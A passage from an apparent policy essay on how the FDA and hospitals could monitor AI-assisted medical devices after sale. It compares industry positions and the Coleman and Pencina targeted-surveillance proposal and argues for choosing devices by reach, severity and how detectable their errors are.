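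Hospitals and manufacturers favour a narrower approach. 24x7 Magazine's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the American Hospital Association wants monitoring to focus on higher-risk devices and worries about the burden on rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients. According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, manufacturers want the FDA to rely on its existing quality rules. Both groups have a financial interest in limiting monitoring because they would bear much of its cost, but the limits on staff and patient numbers are real.

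Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, propose monitoring devices that carry at least a medium risk of harm and can give different outputs for the same input. Some devices would undergo the maker's original tests again, at increasingly long intervals if the results stayed stable. For others, hospitals would record errors, safety events and poor outcomes as they occurred. Hospitals using the same device would pool summary data in a shared registry, so that an unusual result at one would stand out. Participation would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina note that the FDA can already order a manufacturer to study a device after sale, but that its authority is limited and it lacks the resources to do this much more often.

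The shared registry would be useful for attribution, especially if it included hospitals without the device. Choosing devices by whether their outputs vary is less convincing, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still do growing harm if its patients change, staff rely on it too much or someone changes a drug code. The QRISK2 formula never varied, but the software fed it faulty data. Repeating the original tests would not reveal these problems, because an unchanged model will pass them every time. Coleman and Pencina also allow for further tests on hospitals' own data, which could detect a change in patients.

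It would make more sense to choose devices by how many patients they affect, how serious an error could be, and how unlikely staff are to notice one. A sepsis model used in hundreds of hospitals would rank high on all three. Hospitals already record mortality, so a comparison would also cost less.

Basic records, however, take little enough work to keep for every device. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers send the FDA a quarterly update if they have significantly changed a device's training data or the conditions of its use. Hospitals could log their own start dates, versions and alert settings, and keep the scores that staff saw. These facts are hard to recover later, as the hospital in Boston found with its lead-testing alert.
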